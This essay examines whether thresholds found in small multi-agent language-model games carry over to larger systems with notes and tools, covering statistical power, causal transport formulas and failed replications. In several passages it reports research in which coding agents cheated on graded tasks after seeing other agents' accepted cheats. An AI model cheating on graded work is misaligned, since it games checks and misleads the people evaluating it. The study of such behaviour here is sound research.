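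Suppose notes and tools matter less than in the earlier table, and the experimenter runs ten populations at each of seven values. The next table shows how many collapse.

| Selfish share | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small game | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 agents, notes and tools | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The increase in the count from one value to the next is the number of populations that tip between those two values. If we assume each tips at the midpoint, the average threshold is 40% in the small game and 38% in the full system.

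### Why populations count, and agents mostly don't

The bottom row of this table involves 14,000 agents but only 70 observations of collapse. Agents that share a pool or read each other's work affect one another, so their outcomes are not independent.

For outcomes measured on each agent, such as whether it cheats, a standard formula shows how much the agents repeat each other:

effective number = total agents / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

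where m is the number of agents in each network and ρ is the correlation between two agents in the same network. Vaid's network experiment had 12 networks of 256 agents, or 3,072 in all. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 1 + 255 × 0.1 = 26.5, and the 3,072 agents would carry as much information as about 116 independent ones. The margin of error for a rate of 50% would be 9.1 points instead of 1.8.

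Making the networks larger adds little information. With ρ = 0.1, a network of 256 agents gives as much information as 9.7 independent agents, one of 512 gives as much as 9.8, and no network gives more than 10 would. Doubling the number of networks doubles the information. Vaid found more cheating in networks with randomly reshuffled links than in clustered ones (34% against 26%), but notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference, despite its thousands of agents.

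When whole populations settle on one outcome, ρ is close to 1 and each population counts as a single observation. If 12 populations with 30% selfish agents all survive, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 22%, using a 95% limit. If there are only five populations and all survive, it could be as high as 45%. Some of the naming games in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* used five trials per point. Ye and colleagues correctly treated each simulation run as one observation.

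### Showing that two thresholds are equal

The estimated thresholds differ by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. The 95% interval for the difference, −5.4 to +1.4, includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the thresholds are equal. With a fifth as many populations and the same estimates, the difference would be further from significance, and the data would be compatible with a drop of 8 points. Counting "no significant difference" as successful transfer would therefore make success easier to claim from a smaller experiment.

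An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the thresholds differ by at least the tolerated 5 points, and asks whether the data can rule that out in both directions. In practice, the 90% interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −5 and +5. (It is a 90% interval because the test uses a 5% error rate on each side.)

| Populations per value | Estimated difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equal within 5 points? |
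|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | −4.8 to +0.8 | No | Yes |
| 2 | −2 | −8.4 to +4.4 | No | Not shown |

With thousands of populations, a difference of 1 point could be statistically significant but well within the tolerance. An operator worried only about a lower threshold could test just the lower limit.

If the true thresholds are equal and populations vary about as much as in the example, ten populations per value give roughly an 80% chance of passing. All eight conditions would need 560 populations with a total of 61,600 agents, who would make about 3 million decisions over 50 rounds. At Qian's average cost of a third of a cent per model call, and with one call per decision, this would cost about $10,000. Tools would raise the cost considerably because an agent may make many calls for each decision.

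### Preregistered tests that come close

Qian's experiment is the closest to this design in its predictions and verdict rules. Qian publicly recorded each part of the plan before the runs it governed. But Qian used one model and at most 20 agents, and gave the agents no tools or persistent notes.

Vaid's experiments are closer in substance to the evidence needed. The agents had tools, and some of them inherited notes. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, the analysis and a range for each predicted result. One experiment also varied team size. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. These rates count as equal within a margin of 5 percentage points. But this result is weak evidence about larger groups whose members interact, because agents with an empty record had nothing from their teammates to react to. Vaid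 tested notes and networks in separate experiments, so it is unknown whether notes would change how cheating spreads in a network.

### Pearl and Bareinboim's conditions

The full experiment is expensive, so it would be useful to calculate the target's result from the small game and a few observations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is possible. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every variable whose causes may work differently in the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that its causes work the same way in both. If every variable is marked, the small game provides no information about the target.

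An effect carries over unchanged if the marked differences can't influence the outcome once the experimenter has set the treatment. If they can, it may still be possible to adjust for them. Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z a measured characteristic that existed before the treatment. Suppose that, with x and z fixed, the marked differences have no further influence on y. Then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

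The asterisk stands for the target, and do(x) means that the experimenter sets x instead of observing it. The formula weights the small game's result for each value of z by how common that value is in the target.

For example, suppose that with 35% selfish agents, 10% of populations built on model A collapse and 60% of those built on model B do. If the small experiment used each model for half of its populations, 35% of them would have collapsed. If 90% of the target's populations use model A, the formula predicts a collapse rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

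Here z describes a whole population. Applying the formula to individual agents in a mixed population would ignore how they affect each other. Lee's pricing experiments showed that a mixed market can be far from the average of its parts.

The measured characteristic also has to be the right one. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the residents of two cities differ in language skills. Those skills are only a sign of age, which changes how people respond to the treatment. If the ages are the same and people in one city learn languages earlier, reweighting by language skills introduces an error. Researchers can't tell from the data on skills whether the cities differ in age.

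### Why accumulated memory breaks the formula

Agents write their notes after the treatment begins, and the treatment affects what they write, because selfish agents cause shortages and other agents write about them. Suppose that with 40% selfish agents, 10% of populations collapse if their notes are mostly friendly and 70% if they are mostly hostile. The target system has 20% selfish agents, and 10% of its populations have hostile notes. The formula above uses this current share of hostile notes, so it predicts that raising the selfish share to 40% would make 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% of populations collapse. But if the extra selfish agents turn the notes hostile in 80% of populations, the true figure is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 58%.

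Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must instead be P\*(z | do(x)), the notes that would exist in the target after the change:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x)).

This requires knowing how notes develop in the target with 40% selfish agents. If some target populations already have that many, and nothing else about them affects their notes, observing them is enough. Otherwise someone has to run the experiment in the target. Even the corrected formula fails if a hidden cause affects both the notes and the collapse. For example, an early outage could fill the notes with complaints and also drain the pool. If the agents in the small game had no persistent notes, the game produced no results with hostile notes to reweight.

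Medical researchers have the same problem when patients in two trials receive different drugs after their disease gets worse. *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (2026) points out that reweighting can make the patients in one trial resemble those in the other, but can't change the rules doctors used to choose their later treatment.

Experimenters can assign memory directly to agents, which they can't do with patients. They could take notes written in populations with 20% and 40% selfish agents and give each set to new populations with 20% and 40% selfish agents, testing all four combinations. This would separate the immediate effect of more selfish agents from the effect that passes through the notes. *Transporting stochastic direct and indirect effects to new populations* (2019) argues that carrying these separate effects over to a new population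 can help explain why an intervention works differently there. Experimenters could also save a population halfway through a run, copy it, and give only one copy tools. Both copies would then start with the same notes, and each pair would count as one observation. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how agents' tools and skills are evaluated, asks researchers to report whether their conditions share a starting state in this way.

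### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Two settings may differ in how common a characteristic is, in how strongly it affects the outcome, or in whether a causal route exists at all (Khosrowi, 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*). In the credit pool, they could differ in the mix of models, in how much a hostile note raises an agent's next request, or in whether agents can open a second account, which only agents with tools can do. The reweighting formula handles the first kind of difference and assumes that the other two are absent.

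The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes checking the mechanism, a method that *Models and mechanisms* calls comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source, then compare source and target at the steps where an important difference is most likely. Trott describes the main example in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats but not in mice, and it would be unethical to feed them to people to find out which animal people resemble. The first stage of metabolism is similar in all three species. In the second stage, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans don't, so rats were the better model for this question.

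The credit pool also has stages. A selfish prompt makes an agent request more, the requests lower the pool, agents notice or write notes about the shortage, and they then change their requests. Each stage can be compared without running 200 agents together. For example, if 50 agents with tools and a selfish prompt request 1.8 credits on average instead of 1.3, the 40% prediction is very doubtful. Steel recommends looking especially at late stages that every route to the outcome must pass through. Here that stage is total demand, because the pool can't run out unless demand exceeds renewal, whatever strategy the agents use.

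Critics of extrapolation object that this reasoning is circular. To know that the mechanism is the same in the target, researchers have to study the target, and if they know its mechanism well enough, they no longer need the small game. Steel answers that comparing a few well-chosen stages of the mechanism can be enough. Khosrowi accepts this when the effect has already occurred and the question is what caused it, as with cancers in people who had been exposed to aflatoxin. Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is harder, because the late stages, such as total demand among 200 agents with notes and tools, can't be observed until someone tries it.

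The objection has less force for AI agents than for people. A researcher can place one real agent, with all its tools, in front of a nearly empty pool and a set of hostile notes, and repeat this hundreds of times. These tests give partial knowledge of the target at a fraction of the cost of running it, but they can't show which notes 200 agents would write, or what the agents would do with tools that change the system. Trott describes an irrigation project that let Malaysian villagers harvest rice twice a year. Landowners then began renting machines instead of hiring labourers, and customs that had tied rich and poor villagers together fell away. The earlier facts about the village had been correct, but the project changed the structure they described. Agents with tools could also change the system, for example by writing a script that claims credits automatically. Their responses to a low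 pool would then no longer matter.

The table lists what each kind of evidence would support if researchers obtained it for the credit pool.

| Evidence | What it would support |
|---|---|
| More collapses with 50% selfish agents than with 20%, in many target populations | The direction transfers |
| Several models tested in both settings, with the same order | The ranking transfers, for those models |
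| Many values and many populations in each setting | The location of each threshold, and whether the collapse is equally sudden |
| No significant difference between the thresholds | Very little without the interval |
| A passed equivalence test | The number transfers within the stated tolerance, for that model and setup |
| All eight combinations of size, memory and tools | Which change moves the threshold, and whether the effects add up |
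| Reweighting by characteristics fixed beforehand | A prediction for a different mix of populations, if everything else works the same way |
| Reweighting by the target's current notes | No reliable prediction, because the treatment changes the notes |
| Matching responses at several stages | A reason to expect the same direction, and perhaps a rough number |
| A clear mismatch at one stage | A reason to distrust the number before running the full system |

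## What is learnt when a result fails to transfer?

Suppose the pool in the invented experiment runs dry once 11% of the agents are selfish, although the threshold in the small game was 40%. The operator can no longer use the 40% figure to set a limit, but now knows that notes and tools make the pool far more fragile. The small game alone could not have shown this.

A failure to transfer can itself be a finding. A small game represents a claim about what causes an outcome, such as that a pool runs dry when more than 40% of its users are selfish. The richer setting keeps that cause and changes something else. If the outcome changes too, either the added factor matters or the claim was too broad. Often both are true, since a claim that leaves out an important factor is too broad.

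This argument holds only if the small game's result was stable, since otherwise a change in wording alone could explain the difference. The cause must also still operate in the richer setting. The word "selfish" may have a strong effect in a prompt of ten lines and almost none among twenty pages of tool descriptions. The new population would then contain hardly any selfish agents, and its survival would not be evidence about the threshold. Researchers also have to change only the factor they name and measure the outcome equally well in both settings.

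Even when all this holds, finding that an added factor matters can show less than it seems to. In the war game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. War broke out in 65% of these two-agent games, compared with 81.3% when there was a third agent, 100% when agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, and 42.5% when they could exchange messages. The paper links the third agent's effect to greater uncertainty and a stronger incentive to strike first.

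But adding a third agent also adds another possible attacker. If each agent attacks independently with a probability of 41%, war breaks out in 65% of games with two agents and 79% with three. The attacks were not independent, though. Both agents attacked at once in about half of the two-agent wars, which is more often than independent attacks would coincide. Accounting for this lowers the expected rate of war with three agents to at most 76%. Up to about two-thirds of the rise could therefore have occurred without any change in how agents behave.

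### Thresholds that move, disappear, reverse or lose their meaning

If the group still collapses suddenly but at a different threshold, the mechanism has probably survived, and the threshold's value depended on something the small game held constant. It is then worth looking for a unit in which the threshold stays the same, such as the ratio of demand to renewal in the credit pool. The operator might not have thought of that ratio if the 40% threshold had held.

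A threshold disappears if no value of the variable produces a sharp change in the target setting. This suggests that the target setting lacks some condition that the small game met. For example, large Llama 3.1 populations in which any two agents could meet never agreed on "old" or "young", so a committed minority had no convention to overturn.

A threshold can also seem to disappear when it hasn't. The experimenter may have stopped at 50% selfish agents when the threshold was at 70%, or averaging across populations may have hidden it. Suppose ten populations have thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and so on up to 60%. Each collapses suddenly, but they collapse one after another as the selfish share rises, so a graph of their average looks like a gradual decline.

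A reversal is a stronger sign that the original explanation left something out. In theory, memory supports cooperation, but Liu and colleagues found that longer histories usually reduced it, largely because of what the histories contained. The reversal is less surprising given a 2021 study they cite, in which very long memories also reduced human cooperation.

Psychology results sometimes reverse outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes a comparison in which 30 of 217 pairs of laboratory and field results pointed in opposite directions. Most of the reversals were in social psychology. Chance can produce some of them, because an estimate will have the wrong sign about 16% of the time if the true effect is only as large as the estimate's standard error.

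Finally, a threshold can become impossible to define because the actions have changed. In the job queue that Cassel and colleagues studied, for example, researchers must decide what counts as defecting before they can compare the share of defectors with the share in a small game. This kind of failure isn't evidence against the original causal claim, because the richer setting hasn't tested it.

*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that whether laboratory results generalise depends more on the meaning people give to the setting and their actions than on how realistic the setting looks. Similarly, researchers could define defection by its role, for example as taking more than an equal share of what the pool renews. They would have to choose the definition before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one reproduces the old threshold. If no definition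 fits, the small game's main variable may not exist in the target, and a new study should start from what the agents do there.

### Blaming the experiment

The main objection to learning from failures is that a failed transfer may reflect a weak test, a broken tool or altered incentives. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, set out the logic. A prediction follows from a theory only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work:

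T and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ → O.

If the predicted observation doesn't occur, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, and we can't tell which by logic alone. So anyone who wants to keep the theory can always blame an assumption.

Researchers are sometimes right to keep a theory when its predictions fail. Planets once strayed from the positions astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory, and the cause turned out to be bodies nobody knew about. In the 1960s, psychologists found that attitudes hardly predicted behaviour. Their measures of attitudes were at fault, and better measures correlated strongly, at least with what people intended to do.

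Using language models as agents adds auxiliary assumptions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of games about AI development races, checks that the software applies the rules correctly and that agents can recall the rules, work out the current state and calculate the result of a move. Agents could recall the rules and still get the state wrong. In a long game, such an agent might drain a pool because it has lost track of how much is left, even if its prompt tells it to cooperate.

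*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates design faults, such as imprecise prompts or too many possible actions, from limits of the models themselves. The paper is about simulations of people, but the distinction is useful here too. If agents take too many credits because a tool's instructions are unclear, clearer instructions should restore the old threshold. If the threshold doesn't return, unclear instructions can't fully explain the failure.

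Four conditions make a failed transfer harder to explain away. If other researchers have replicated the source result, it is unlikely to have been a fluke. If the experimenter recorded the prediction beforehand, nobody can say afterwards that the claim never covered agents with notes. A test with enough populations would probably have found the threshold if it were still there. If only one factor changed, that factor or something that comes with it must be responsible. Better measurement in the new test is a poor reason to dismiss the failure. One team that failed to replicate a famous experiment on walking speed had timed people with laser beams instead of stopwatches, and Earp and Trafimow count this in the team's favour.

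Uygun-Tunc argues in *What is an informative replication?* that a replication is informative when it tests an assumption that the researchers named in advance. If a study changes many things at once and fails, any of the changes may be responsible. By this standard, we learn little about naming games from the lack of agreement on Moltbook, because the two settings differ in at least five ways.

A result that does transfer can also be uninformative. In 1903, the physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many French researchers confirmed it, all by judging the brightness of a dim thread by eye. When the physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a prism the experiment depended on, observers still reported the rays. Similarly, ten studies of AI agents could agree because they all use the same faulty program to detect cheating. Even a genuine match may support only some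 uses. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce a group's average behaviour and still be inadequate for explaining it or for designing an intervention.

### How much one failure should change a belief

Suppose we think there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the 40% threshold will hold for agents with tools. A careful test would show a failure 10% of the time even if the threshold holds, and 80% of the time if it doesn't. A failure therefore multiplies the odds by 10/80, which lowers them to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%.

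Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the tool for claiming credits is broken, and that the test always fails if it is. The chance of a failure is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% if the threshold holds and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% if it doesn't. The odds fall only to 4 × 55/90, or about 2.4 to 1.

| | Tool known to work | Tool may be broken |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the threshold holds | 10% | 55% |
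| Chance of failure if it doesn't hold | 80% | 90% |
| Probability that it holds, before the test | 80% | 80% |
| Probability that it holds, after a failure | 33% | 71% |

In the second case, there is also an 81% chance that the tool was broken, so the experimenter should check it before running anything else. If the tool worked, the probability that the threshold holds drops to 33%. If it was broken, the probability returns to 80%, because we have learnt nothing about the threshold from the test.

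Repeated failures can overcome even a strong belief. In an example by Earp and Trafimow, someone starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of a finding. The odds fall to 0.54 to 1 after ten failed replications, each of which multiplies them by between 0.5 and 0.8. But the failures must be independent evidence. If the credit experiment failed ten times in a row with the same unchecked tool, the failures would mostly show that the tool was broken. The probability that the threshold holds would be 78%, higher than after one failure.

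### What artificial games are for

Some researchers never meant their results to transfer. In 1983, the psychologist Mook defended artificial experiments against the complaint that they don't generalise to the real world. An experiment may test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does. When researchers do generalise, an artificial setting can strengthen their case.

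This defence suits several of the agent games. The naming games show that agents rewarded only for matching one partner at a time can come to share a name across a whole population, and this remains true whatever happens on Moltbook. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents followed the majority on meaningless letters without earning points for it. Because the setting was so bare, this result is good evidence that agents can conform without an incentive.

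Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thinks Mook may concede too much, because an artificial observation can be better evidence than a realistic one. Suppose a road is wet, and we want to know whether it rained or someone washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town don't help much, since someone may have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much less like a wet road, but they point to rain. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of memory with invented friendly histories, which were informative in the same way, although a deployed agent is unlikely to have such a record.

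Neither argument helps an operator who needs a safety limit. An operator who knows that one population can collapse at 40% selfish agents still can't predict at what percentage another system will collapse, or how often. Researchers who defend a threshold as a demonstration of what can happen need further evidence to offer it as a safety limit too.

Guala and Mittone, in *Experiments in Economics*, describe the laboratory as a step between theory and the real economy. Experimenters begin with a simple setting and then add features of the real one, as drug researchers move from animals to people in ideal conditions and then to patients in more realistic ones. Someone who doubts that a result will carry over should name a specific difference between the two settings, so that the experimenter can add it to the experiment and test whether it matters.

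Guala and Mittone's own example comes from experiments on tax evasion. People paid much less tax immediately after an audit, as if they thought another was unlikely so soon. The effect persisted through several changes to the experiment, and a similar bias appeared in an unrelated game with rotating wheels. Guala and Mittone still suspect that the effect may not occur among real taxpayers, because some governments audit people with erratic payments more often. If researchers found the effect under other governments but not under these, the failure to transfer would support this explanation.

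Guala and Mittone say that many experiments contribute to a "library of phenomena", which others can consult case by case. A failed transfer would improve the library by adding a condition under which the phenomenon doesn't occur. Guala (2005), in *Experiments as Mediators*, argues that we have no reason to assume in advance that a laboratory result does or doesn't apply elsewhere, and that a successful argument has to combine laboratory and field evidence. This seems too strong if it rules out using past comparisons of laboratory and field results. When only 30 of 217 results reversed in the field, we can reasonably expect that the next one probably won't, although that record concerns people. Jones (2011), in *External Validity and Libraries of Phenomena*, objects more broadly that Guala's views are unjustified and could undermine experimental economics if economists widely adopted them.

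Sometimes it is easier to change the target to fit the experiment than to keep extending the experiment. Guala and Mittone note that the designers of American auctions for communication licences shaped the market to fit prototypes that had worked in the laboratory. Operators of AI agents can often do the same. If a threshold holds for agents with a short history window but fails for agents with permanent notes, the operator could delete the notes, provided the agents can do their work without them.

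### False safety and false alarms

If a reassuring result fails to transfer, operators who relied on it were less safe than they thought. Vaid's coding agents, for example, rarely cheated until they saw an accepted cheat, so a test of single agents would have been falsely reassuring. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. When an alarming result fails to transfer, operators may have restricted a system that would have worked. Cheating spread on the networks' first problem but not on their second, so anyone who expected it to spread again would have raised a false alarm.

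One of the two errors can be much more harmful than the other. Suppose a collapse would do the operator 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary limit on selfish agents. The limit is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collapse without it is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. In the credit tool example, there was a 20% chance before any test that the 40% threshold wouldn't hold. If that would mean a collapse at the planned share of 30%, the operator should impose the limit without waiting for a failure. Even a success in the careful test would raise the probability that the threshold holds to only 94.7%, below the 95% needed to lift the limit.

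These consequences affect what the operator should do, but not how likely the threshold is to hold. The same evidence could justify the opposite decision if, for example, the limit would shut down a service that people urgently need. Whether a result is reassuring also depends on the operator's goal, since a critical mass of 2% is alarming to an operator who wants to protect a good convention but welcome to one who wants to replace a bad one.

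### Failures that nobody reports

Other researchers can learn from a failed transfer only if they hear about it. According to Earp and Trafimow, journals have long preferred new and statistically significant findings, so researchers leave many of their failures unpublished. In a survey they cite, 67% of psychologists admitted to selectively reporting studies that had "worked".

Tests of transfer are especially prone to selective publication because they change the original experiment on purpose. Earp and Trafimow quote a warning from other psychologists that researchers can blame a failure on those changes and dismiss it, so that only successes are published. Suppose twenty teams test a threshold in richer settings and it holds in eight of them. If all eight successes are published but only three of the twelve failures are, the published success rate will be 73% instead of 40%.

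Agent experiments may make the problem worse. Runs are often cheap, so a team can keep adjusting the prompt until the old threshold reappears and then report only the last version. A company that privately finds that a safety limit fails once agents have tools can fix its own product without telling others, who go on using the limit. Published failures may also be more extreme than typical ones, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper than a threshold that moved by a few points or an inconclusive test.

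Preregistration helps because a public plan lets others notice when a result is missing. Qian reported a "cannot answer" verdict under such a plan, and Vaid reported the problem on which nobody cheated. A failure report should also state which assumptions the team checked, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a threshold moved or a tool didn't work.
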